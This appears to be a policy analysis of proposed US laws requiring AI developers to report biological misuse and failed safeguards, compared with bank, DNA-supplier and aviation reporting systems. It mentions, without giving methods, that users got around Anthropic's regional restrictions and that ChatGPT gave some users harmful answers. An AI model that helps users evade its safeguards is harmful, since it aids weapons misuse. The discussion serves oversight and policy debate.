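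Someone who runs an open-weight agent and an open biological tool on their own computer needs no account with any AI company. The best remaining chance to notice them may come when they order synthetic DNA, so the Forum also supports screening those orders. The Forum reports that updated screening software can detect some dangerous sequences that AI has rewritten or a buyer has split into fragments, but suppliers will have to keep updating the software as the design tools improve.

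## What would the proposed reporting duties require?

Four proposals from the summer of 2026 would require frontier developers to report incidents to the US government. Two are bills before the U.S. House of Representatives. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. The third proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and later drew on for the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The fourth is the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which recommends rules that would apply to Anthropic and its competitors.

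The proposals differ most in what a developer has to report. Depending on the proposal, a developer must report when a model has contributed to harm, when a safeguard has failed, or when a model has a dangerous capability. None of them requires a report solely because a user tried to get help with a biological weapon.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | June discussion draft | Anthropic's framework |
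|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Same, if revenue exceeds $50 million | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year |
| Trigger that could cover biology | "Capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate" a weapon, and some near misses | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | "A failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" | "harm resulting from the materialization of a Catastrophic Risk" |
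| Deadline | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for an incident that poses imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours for an incident that poses imminent danger | 15 days |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police for imminent danger | Director of the federal AI testing centre; police for imminent danger | A federal agency, not yet chosen |
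| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | Rises with repeat violations and worldwide revenue |

### The FRONTIER Act and harm

For biological misuse, the FRONTIER Act largely copies California's definition of an incident, including its thresholds for casualties and damage. The main difference is that California's definition requires expert-level assistance, while the bill's requires "assistance that is not publicly available". Fairly basic laboratory advice could therefore count under the bill if the user could not have found it elsewhere.

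This difference would not have affected either 2026 episode. None of the research in Anthropic's five cases is known to have hurt anyone, so the company would have had nothing to report. OpenAI would not have had to report the ChatGPT users either, however accurate the answers they received, and the same is true under California's law. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger has the same limitation.

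The bill is stricter than the state laws about other dangers. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was injured. It would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But if a customer used the same model through an ordinary account to work on a pathogen, the developer would not have to report this until the work caused harm.

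The bill's rules on outside assessment might reveal more about misuse than its incident rule. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably meet these thresholds. The organisation would examine how the developer monitors and reduces catastrophic risk, and the developer would have to give it the records it reasonably needed. The organisation would send the government an assessment at least every six months, and the developer would publish a redacted copy.

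Such an evaluator could ask OpenAI for the records of users it had banned over biology and question its decision not to refer them. If the evaluator had earlier found OpenAI's protections acceptable and the records showed otherwise, it would have seven days to tell the government. But it would be judging the company's handling of catastrophic risk, so a few requests for household poisons might not change its conclusion. It would have no specific duty to identify the users. The assessments would also be slow to start, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an evaluator.

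An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. No other part of the government could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit actions like the export control directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, although officials could try to avoid the limit by citing a different reason.

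### Anthropic's framework would not cover its own cases

In its June framework, Anthropic recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's and a similar definition of a critical safety incident. Developers would have to report biological misuse only after it had contributed to catastrophic harm, so the five cases Anthropic chose to publish in September would not have been reportable. Anthropic had found the chikungunya and bird flu research in May, so it already knew about some of this activity when it published the framework.

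This is not necessarily inconsistent, since a company can think the law should require little and still choose to disclose more. Anthropic also addresses misuse elsewhere in the framework, where it asks governments to set up two-way channels for sharing intelligence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with legal protection for companies that share information. These channels would suit a case like the chikungunya platform, which Anthropic reported voluntarily. But Anthropic asks only that governments *allow* companies to share intelligence, so a company in OpenAI's position could have kept its cases private.

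Anthropic also proposes public risk reports at least every six months, which could reveal some misuse. Each report would have to cover biological weapons as one of four risks. It would summarise what the developer's models can do, the threats the developer is tracking, its measures against each, and the remaining risk. The listed contents do not include how many people sought dangerous help or what they did.

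The framework does include a more general test. A reader should be able to reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" as someone with all the developer's information. A developer would fail that test if it omitted misuse that made its models look substantially more dangerous. It is unclear whether Anthropic's five cases are misuse of that kind. They show that scientists connected to state institutions routinely get past its regional restrictions, which is relevant to any claim that those restrictions reduce the risk. However, Anthropic did not present them as evidence that Claude was bringing a biological attack close, so it could probably have omitted them and still described the overall risk fairly.

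OpenAI would have had more trouble leaving out the ChatGPT exchanges. If its models had given many users accurate instructions for biological weapons, a report that described its safeguards without mentioning this would have been misleading. If nearly all the answers concerned poisons, as the company's reply to the Journal suggests, the omission would be easier to defend. Either way, a report that covered the exchanges would help the public judge the safeguards but would not help the police stop anyone, because it would describe a pattern without naming users and might appear months after the conversations.

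Anthropic's proposed framework would also have an independent evaluator review each risk report. The evaluator would see the unredacted version, could ask about the safeguards, and would be largely free to publish its disagreements. It would be entitled to "reasonable responses to relevant questions", which is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's access to records because an evaluator who didn't know that a company had banned hundreds of users might not ask about the bans.

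### The June draft and failed safeguards

The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have covered the ChatGPT answers. It counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was injured and whatever the user intended. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so a model that gave a user accurate instructions for a biological weapon had not behaved as the company intended. OpenAI would have had to report the answer within 15 days of discovering it.

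Anthropic's cases fit this trigger less well. Its classifier let most of the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin work through as designed, and the weaker models in the bird flu case never had the stricter protections, so no safeguard malfunctioned in these cases. A regulator could call the ban in the chikungunya case a failure, since the operator soon returned. Anthropic could reply that a ban is a measure the company takes against a customer, not one of the *model's* measures.

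The trigger would have weakened the incentive to adopt ambitious safeguards, because a company whose safeguards sometimes failed would have had to file reports, while one that never tried to block dual-use research would have had little to report about it. The wording also set no minimum level of danger, so OpenAI might have had to treat every high-risk biology question that its models failed to refuse as a separate incident.

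When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month, they replaced this trigger with the harm-based wording, perhaps because the draft was so broad. They could instead have narrowed the trigger, for example to failures that gave a user serious help with a weapon. Replacing it removed the provision most likely to have applied to OpenAI.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act and capability

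Moran's bill is the only one of the four proposals that would require developers to report a model's capabilities. A developer would have to report capabilities that could materially enable or accelerate the development, acquisition or use of a biological weapon, even if nobody had used the model for this purpose. The duty would cover only capabilities that could do so "by providing uplift to actors that would not otherwise possess such capabilities" at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety.

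The Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers and could base that decision on what a model can do. It could therefore include a capable model trained with too little computing power to meet the thresholds in state law. The duty could also apply to a company that retrains someone else's model until it becomes dangerous.

Models that OpenAI rates High or Anthropic places at CB-1 would probably meet the biological trigger. The bill might require a report even if a company assigned the rating only as a precaution, because it applies when the developer knows or "reasonably believes" that the model has capabilities that *could* help. Many of these ratings are already public in system cards, so the government would mainly gain details that companies leave out of the public versions.

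None of Anthropic's users in the five cases would have triggered a report by asking for help, but their work could have been evidence of what the models can do. The orthopoxvirus case is the best candidate for such evidence because Claude Opus 5 produced a complete research plan in about an hour, and the bill mentions speed. However, the applicants appear to have been trained scientists who could have written the plan themselves. Whether the case counted would depend on how a court or the Commerce Department read the phrase about actors who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities". The experienced laboratory could already do the work, though perhaps not that fast, so the case might count only if "capabilities" includes speed.

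Claude's help with the venom and toxin design systems raises the same question. The bird flu and chikungunya cases are weaker, because clerical help and editing provide little evidence of whether Claude could supply scarce expertise.

Accurate answers about biological weapons, like those the Journal reported ChatGPT users receiving, would be good evidence that a model could help people who lacked the knowledge. OpenAI would have had seven days to report this capability once it reasonably believed the model had it. It might have had to report only once, since hundreds of similar answers could be evidence of one capability.

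The bill also covers some near misses. A developer must report if a listed type of harm was "reasonably likely to occur" and would have posed a serious risk, but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. One example in the text is "the absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". Something close to this may have happened with ChatGPT, where the safeguards failed and the users apparently did nothing with the answers.

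But the example is hard to reconcile with the rest of the rule. If a user never intended to make a weapon, OpenAI could argue that harm was never reasonably likely. The case of the user who mentioned killing their parents would be easier to call a near miss, because that user had a possible motive and a method. OpenAI could still say that a poisoning in one household would not pose a serious risk to *public* safety, or that an ordinary poison is not a chemical weapon.

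The near-miss rule probably wouldn't apply to Anthropic's scientists. Anthropic did not allege that they intended harm, so it had little basis for saying that harm was likely. The rule also excludes cases in which a company's own safeguards prevented the harm, so a developer whose classifier stopped a determined attacker would not have to report it. The authorities might still want to know, because the attacker could try another model.

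A developer would have to include any known or suspected threat actor in its report, so a report about a model could also identify a user. The Commerce Department could pass the information to intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Of the four proposals, this bill offers the clearest way for the police to learn the name of someone like the ChatGPT users. The bill makes no explicit exception to the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 law that restricts disclosure of users' messages, so it is unclear how much of a conversation a developer could hand over.

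Under the bill, developers would have seven days to report, or less if the department set a shorter deadline for imminent or ongoing risks. The Secretary of Commerce would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and the chairs of certain committees about a report of imminent or ongoing serious harm.

The public would not see the reports. Courts could not admit them as evidence against the developer, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use a report to respond to a danger or to check compliance with the reporting duty itself, and the developer would remain liable for any wrongdoing that someone could prove without the report. These protections should make companies more candid, but they would also limit a regulator's power to demand better biological safeguards for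 ChatGPT after learning of repeated failures.

### What would happen to state laws

Moran's federal bill has no clause overriding state law, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their own reporting duties. Those states could not use the federal reports to regulate a developer or release them under their public records laws.

The FRONTIER Act would override much more state law. Under section 9, which has no end date, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Developers would probably argue that this ends the main duties in all three states' laws. A state could reply that "new" protects duties that existed before the federal law, although the word "enforce" suggests that Congress also meant to reach existing ones.

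Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from requiring some reports that the bill itself would not require. The ban covers state duties to report any event that bears on a model's *potential* to contribute to catastrophic harm, whereas the federal duty to report misuse begins only after harm occurs. If New York's new AI office required developers to report serious attempts to obtain help with a biological weapon, the bill would probably block that rule without creating a federal equivalent.

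States could still apply general laws that don't single out AI developers, such as a law requiring any business to report a threatened murder. They could also regulate people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the reporting rules. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, because it falls outside the three areas. That would be important for employees like those who spoke to the Journal, since the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent of the June draft's whistleblower section.

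The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed this and warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state measures in court. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill would have required safety incident reports within 15 days. The bill died in the state senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia says that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that he plans to bring his bill back.

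Anthropic says Congress should not override state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. Even then, Anthropic wants Congress to override only state rules on the specific functions the federal law covers. The requirement to match the framework is demanding for audits and risk reports, but it would do little to protect a stricter state rule on misuse. The framework doesn't require developers to report misuse that has caused no harm, so a federal law could match it without requiring such reports.

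The technology industry argues for a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, and the case for replacing the state rules on frontier incidents is weaker because California, New York and Illinois already use nearly the same definition.

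President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and also cut off certain federal broadband money to states whose laws were "onerous". In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that some state AI laws already conflict with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By late November, no statute had settled the question in the administration's favour.

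### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December, Keith reported. The AI Incident Reporting Act was introduced on 25 June, according to the House's record. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no further action as of early September. The bill then had six sponsors, three from each party. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends, and Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026) reports that Congress is scheduled to adjourn before Christmas.

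Democrats won control of both chambers in November, which gives Trahan more influence over the next version of the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she is rewriting the bill to cover more kinds of safety incident and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Moran, a Republican, will be in the minority, but he co-chairs a new bipartisan House group that plans to help write AI bills.

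Trahan's revised bill, which she summarized on 19 November, replaces section 9's ban with what she calls "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. New York could then require developers to report attempted biological misuse even if Congress did not. A federal deadline of 72 hours might replace California's 15-day deadline. Courts or regulators would still have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as more protective. Trahan had not released the full text as of 29 November, so it was unclear whether her wider list of incidents would include misuse that had hurt nobody.

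## Should the law require companies to disclose biological misuse?

People who call for more disclosure of biological misuse often want different things. A public disclosure duty would require a company to publish the misuse it finds, as Anthropic did voluntarily in September 2026. A confidential reporting duty would require it to report misuse to a government body, which could investigate a named person. An information-sharing duty would require it to warn other AI companies, which could look for the same person among their own customers.

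Someone can support one of these duties and oppose another. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), Geist would rather companies be open about their policies than file more police reports, whereas Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants companies to report suspicious users, as banks do. The public might learn nothing from the reports Marple wants, and Geist's proposal would reveal nothing about individual users.

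Sharing and incident reporting also differ in timing. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the industry body, says sharing can be voluntary, informal and continuous, so a company can raise a concern before it is sure that anything has happened. The Forum defines incident reporting as taking place after the event, within a set period, and usually going one way, from industry to an authority.

### The case for a duty

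Anthropic mainly argues that AI companies see dangerous work that governments can't. Marple, who has also worked at Google, adds that a conversation with a chatbot reveals much more about a person's aims than a search query does. Records of these conversations can be especially detailed in biology, as they were in the bird flu case.

Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, thinks companies still see too little to judge whether a threat is real. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he points out that the police in Tumbler Ridge already knew about the attacker's mental-health crises and had once seized guns from the home, while OpenAI had only the conversations.

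His example also supports the opposite conclusion. If the police have part of the evidence and a company has the rest, neither can assess the danger until one of them shares what it knows. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI threat fusion center" to address this problem, since much of what governments know about hostile actors' plans is classified. This argument supports confidential reporting but does little to support public disclosure, because an intelligence agency would need the name of the laboratory, which Anthropic rightly left out of its public report.

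A ban is also much less effective when the user can switch to another company's model. Warning other companies would help, but not if the user switched to an open-weight model. A government can investigate the person instead of the account, but its options are limited if that person works for another state, as some of the scientists in Anthropic's cases may have done. Intelligence agencies might still find the information useful, even if the police could not act on it.

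Voluntary disclosure is also selective. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its September cases as "the most notable and novel threat activity" it had found. Marple says OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology. OpenAI says it is cautious because a police interview can be distressing for someone who has done nothing wrong, and both explanations could be true.

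Daniel Ho of Stanford University wants governments to collect reports of harmful events after a model's release, because testing beforehand "is not enough", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argues that such reports narrow the gap between what companies and governments know.

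A legal duty to disclose misuse would still leave companies to decide which cases met the definition. AI firms prefer to keep that discretion. They argue that flexible responses let them address threats without disrupting legitimate work, according to IBTimes UK. Published totals could also mislead. If one company found 100 serious cases in ten million biology conversations and another found ten in one million, their rates would be the same, but the first would appear to have ten times the problem. A law could address this by requiring companies to publish how many conversations they checked, as well as how many users they banned and reported.

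Publishing the rules behind those decisions would help too. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, objects to "a private threshold that nobody can examine", although he opposes a blanket duty to report every disturbing conversation. He supports Canada's Bill C-34, which was still before Parliament in September. The bill would make AI chatbot services publish safety plans with evidence that their measures work. A similar rule for biology would let outsiders judge a company's policy without learning anything about its users.

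A company that stays silent about misuse can gain an advantage over one that discloses it. Anthropic's report produced headlines linking Claude to biological weapons, while OpenAI's cases stayed out of the news until people spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Requiring all companies to disclose would remove some of that advantage. Anthropic may also have benefited from looking vigilant, but a company can expect that benefit only from cases that make it look good. It has much less reason to volunteer that its model gave someone accurate instructions for a weapon, so a legal requirement would matter most when safeguards fail.

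Marple's experience suggests that legal duties affect what companies report. He says that during his time at OpenAI, the investigations team mainly told law enforcement about child sexual abuse material, which federal law required it to report. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI has since made many more referrals of other kinds.

A national disclosure requirement would not bind every competitor. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that excludes the United States, found no binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents outside the EU. Brazil and Japan require reports only from public bodies, which report to another part of the government. An American law would still cover the companies that develop most of the strongest models.

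### The case against

Published details could help attackers, either by describing dangerous biology or by revealing what a safeguard lets through. Anthropic took a small risk of this kind when it disclosed that its classifier had allowed most of the venom and toxin work. Careful drafting can avoid most of this risk, and totals would be almost useless to an attacker. Confidential reports carry a different risk, because a government database of dangerous conversations would be worth stealing. A company could reduce that risk by leaving the model's full answer out of its report, which would still identify the user and explain the company's concern.

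Reports could also bring innocent scientists under suspicion. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, calls work in chemistry and biology "very dual use", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A virologist reported by mistake might face police questions or lose a security clearance without learning why. Mike Zajko, a sociologist quoted in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, warns more generally that AI companies already hold very sensitive information, and that requiring them to share it with the police would amplify existing privacy concerns.

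Anthropic answers that requests which look harmless on their own can provide "clear warning signs of misuse" when investigators analyse them together (quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*). This supports careful review before a company files a report, but the review could still be wrong. A law could also forbid agencies to penalise anyone based on a report alone, and require them to delete reports they had cleared.

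If companies shared the names of users they had banned and acted on each other's bans, one mistaken decision could cut a scientist off from every major model, with no court or regulator to appeal to. Public reports that don't name users pose much less danger to individuals.

Mike German, a former FBI agent, worries that more reports could overwhelm law enforcement, which can do little with information that is not "timely, relevant and actionable". The earlier false-alarm calculation shows why this is a serious risk in biology. As an indication of the possible scale, the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material received more than 36 million reports in 2023, over 90% of them from five services (Park, 2025, *Digital Dog Sniffers*). Companies typically find this material by matching files against known images, but they have no comparable way to tell whether a virology project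 is a cover for misuse.

Diab expects companies to over-report if they are liable for missing a threat. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in three months suggest that a company makes far fewer reports when it sets its own threshold. A law could limit over-reporting by punishing only companies that knowingly fail to report, as the law on child sexual abuse material does.

An independent body could also sort the reports before the police saw them. For reports about biology, it could employ virologists, whom most police forces lack. Diab accepts that such a body would reduce over-reporting, but objects that companies would still have to scan private conversations continuously to supply it with reports. He prefers voluntary standards that companies develop with governments, police and health professionals.

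A company might respond to a reporting duty by looking for misuse less. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, recognises this danger but still supports a narrow duty to protect or warn. She bases this on a California case in which a patient killed a woman after telling his therapist that he intended to. The court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously endanger. Twenty-nine US states now impose some version of this duty on therapists, and another 17 permit them to warn.

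Lior would apply the duty to conversations that a company's systems already flag, and expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defence. Her argument is stronger against a company that switches off its monitoring than against one that never builds monitoring, or one that moves more customers to contracts under which it keeps no conversations. The therapist's duty also works best when there is an identifiable victim, and someone developing a pathogen may not threaten anyone in particular.

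### When a company becomes an agent of the state

Legislators could forbid companies from deliberately avoiding evidence of misuse, but such a rule would come closer to compelling a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It applies to a private company's search only if the company acts as an "instrument or agent" of the government, in which case a court may exclude the evidence from a criminal trial. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, opposes Marple's proposal because he fears that compulsory reporting would turn companies' present investigations into unconstitutional searches.

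The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak* shows how courts decide whether a company that searches its users' files is acting for the government. Google's software flagged four files in a user's account, an employee looked at them, and Google reported them as child sexual abuse material. The user argued that federal law had made Google an agent of the state. The court disagreed because the government had taken no part in the search and Google had its own business reasons to keep such material off its service. The reporting law also states that it doesn't require companies to search.

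The court contrasted Google with the railway companies in a 1989 US Supreme Court case about testing staff for drugs and alcohol. The Supreme Court treated those companies as agents of the government because federal rules authorised the tests, stopped employees from refusing them and barred the companies from bargaining away their right to test.

A duty to report what a company happens to find is therefore much safer than a duty to search, but it leaves the company free to search less and so find less. The Cooper Davis Act, a bill on drug sales that expired in January 2025, was an attempt to limit that freedom. It would not have required online services to search for drug crimes, but it would not have let a service "deliberately blind itself" to obvious ones. Although Park expects that courts would still have treated the companies as private actors, she argues that the bill would have encouraged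 mass automated searches for a kind of crime that depends heavily on context. Biological misuse depends on context at least as much as drug sales do.

Courts have not settled whether the Fourth Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. In a case about the messaging app Kik, a federal appeals court ruled that the company's search was private but that the centre receiving its reports was a government body, as Mondaq explains. In June, a brief by the privacy group PPSA (2026) urged the US Supreme Court to consider both reports that the law compels a company to make and files that none of its staff have viewed. Courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open these unviewed files. A company avoids part of that dispute if an employee reads a conversation before the company reports it, as OpenAI says happens there.

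The constitutional problem is also smaller for some users abroad. In 1990, the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreign citizen's home in Mexico from a search by American agents. The same reasoning might apply to a scientist abroad who uses Claude, though the conversations may be stored on American servers. It would not apply to a ChatGPT user in the United States.

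| Argument | Public disclosure | Confidential reporting | Sharing among companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies see what governments cannot | Weak support, since reports omit names | Strong support | Little support |
| A banned user can move | Little support | Supports it, especially if the user moves to an open-weight model | Strong support |
| Voluntary disclosure is selective | Strong support | Some support | Some support |
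| Silent rivals gain | Strong support | Some support | Little support |
| Details may teach attackers | Strong objection to detail, weak objection to totals | Risk of theft or leaks | Risk of theft or leaks |
| Innocent scientists may suffer | Smaller risk if anonymous | Strong objection | Strong objection if companies copy each other's bans |
| Authorities may drown in reports | Does not apply | Strong objection to a broad trigger | Companies could face a similar overload |
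| Companies may stop looking | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Compelled searches may be unconstitutional | Weak objection to totals | Strong objection to a duty to search | Weaker if the government is not involved |

### Three systems that already exist

Banks, suppliers of synthetic DNA and pilots all report dangerous or suspicious events, under very different rules.

| | Banks | DNA suppliers | Pilots |
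|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspicious transactions, generally of $5,000 or more | A hazardous sequence and unresolved doubts about the customer | A safety problem or near miss |
| Compulsory in the US? | Yes | No general duty | No |
| Recipient | Treasury Department | FBI | NASA |
| Deadline | 30 days, or 60 if the bank has no suspect | None fixed | 10 days to qualify for relief from penalties |
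| Confidentiality | The bank may not tell the customer | No dedicated law | NASA removes names |
| Legal protection | Immunity from civil lawsuits over the report | No dedicated law | Limited relief from penalties |
| Volume | About 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023 | No official public count | About 100,000 reports a year |

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves illegal money or has no apparent lawful purpose. It must also run a programme to look for such transactions. Marple has this model in mind. Diab discusses the Canadian version, in which a national agency receives the banks' reports and decides which to pass to the police.

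Legal immunity makes it easier for banks to report suspicious activity, but a low threshold for reporting, combined with penalties for failing to report, produces a huge number of reports. In a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of reports. The group wanted lighter rules, and a report can be useful without a follow-up call, so the figure probably understates the reports' value. It still suggests that a law on biological misuse shouldn't use "suspicious" as its only test for what companies must report.

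The secrecy rule would be awkward to apply to AI companies. A bank can file a report and leave the account open so the customer suspects nothing, but an AI company that bans a user alerts them. The company could delay the ban if investigators asked, but it would then have to withhold useful answers from a possibly dangerous user without making the restriction obvious.

Banks also know their customers' identities, which AI companies often don't, and can apply a dollar threshold, which has no equivalent in biology. The constitutional position also differs. In 1976, the US Supreme Court held that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records, which is one reason Congress can demand so much from banks. The Court has not ruled the same way on chatbot conversations, which may include medical or family secrets.

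The US Department of Health and Human Services published its current guidance on screening DNA orders in 2023. It asks suppliers to check the sequence and the customer. If a sequence raises concern, the supplier should find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A supplier that can't resolve its doubts should refuse the order and contact the FBI. The guidance also asks suppliers to keep records for at least eight years.

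This is the most useful model for a biological trigger, because neither a dangerous subject nor an unusual customer is enough for a report. An AI company could ask a user to verify their institution and purpose, and report only if serious doubts remained. The chikungunya request might have met this test, since the user had concealed their location and the application seemed to hide a military institute's role. A virologist at a known hospital could resolve the same doubts by email.

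Voluntary DNA screening can also put careful companies at a disadvantage, because questioning customers costs money and may send them to a supplier that doesn't ask. In a 2023 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of a dangerous virus. Gounder counts DNA screening among the gaps in American rules, and Anthropic wants governments to make it compulsory, including for manufacturers of machines that synthesise DNA in a customer's own laboratory.

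The comparison with DNA suppliers fails because AI companies have less time to respond and vastly more requests to screen. A supplier has a delivery address and can hold an order while it asks questions, whereas a chatbot answers within seconds. A supplier can also check an order against a list of known hazards, but an AI company has to interpret a conversation.

**Near-miss reports to NASA.** In 1974, an airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning everyone else. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 partly as a result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites it as an example of confidential reporting.

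NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration so that people can report mistakes without writing directly to the regulator that might punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes reports in a searchable database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if there was no accident or crime and the pilot has no other recent violation.

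A similar system would work well for reporting failed safeguards. A company, or an employee acting alone, could report that a model had given accurate instructions for a weapon, and an independent body could warn other developers without publishing the method. A large number of reports would do less harm than in banking, because nobody would treat each one as an accusation. The system would also address part of Marple's complaint that companies avoid volunteering evidence against their own products.

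However, the aviation system excludes crimes, and NASA passes any report of one to the authorities with the reporter's name still attached. Pilots mostly report honest mistakes, often their own. An AI company would sometimes be reporting a customer who might intend to kill people, and the report would be of little use without that customer's name. The NASA model therefore suits reports about safeguards but not reports about dangerous users, for which the two-part test in DNA screening is a better starting point.

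### Sharing among AI companies

AI companies already have a voluntary system for warning each other. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The Forum's executive director told Congress in June 2026 that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026).

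The agreement covers information about chemical and biological capabilities, but it may not cover an ordinary customer who asks for help with a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* defines threats as attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. The chikungunya platform would probably qualify because its operator got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, but a person who asked ChatGPT for a poison through their own account might not. The Forum says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but it doesn't mention warnings about individual users.

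Outsiders can't check how well the system works. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. xAI and the Chinese developers of leading open-weight models are not members, so a user banned by all six members could still use their models.

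The main legal obstacles to sharing threat information are privacy law and antitrust law, which makes rivals wary of coordinating. Anthropic's framework would give companies that share this information legal protection and exemptions from antitrust rules. It would also let AI companies exchange warnings with biotechnology firms, so a DNA supplier might learn that a new customer had just lost access to a chatbot. US banks have had similar protection since 2001, when Congress allowed them to share suspicions of money laundering and terrorism with each other.

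The Stored Communications Act generally lets a provider share account records, as opposed to message contents, more freely with a private company than with the government. If the Act applies to chatbots, an AI company could therefore find it legally easier to warn a competitor about an account than to tell the police.

Such protection would permit sharing without requiring it. A legal duty to share would raise harder questions, because companies would have to send sensitive information to competitors, some with poor security. A law could limit the duty to the details needed to recognise a returning user or repair a shared weakness. It could also require each company to review the evidence itself before banning anyone, and give users a way to appeal.
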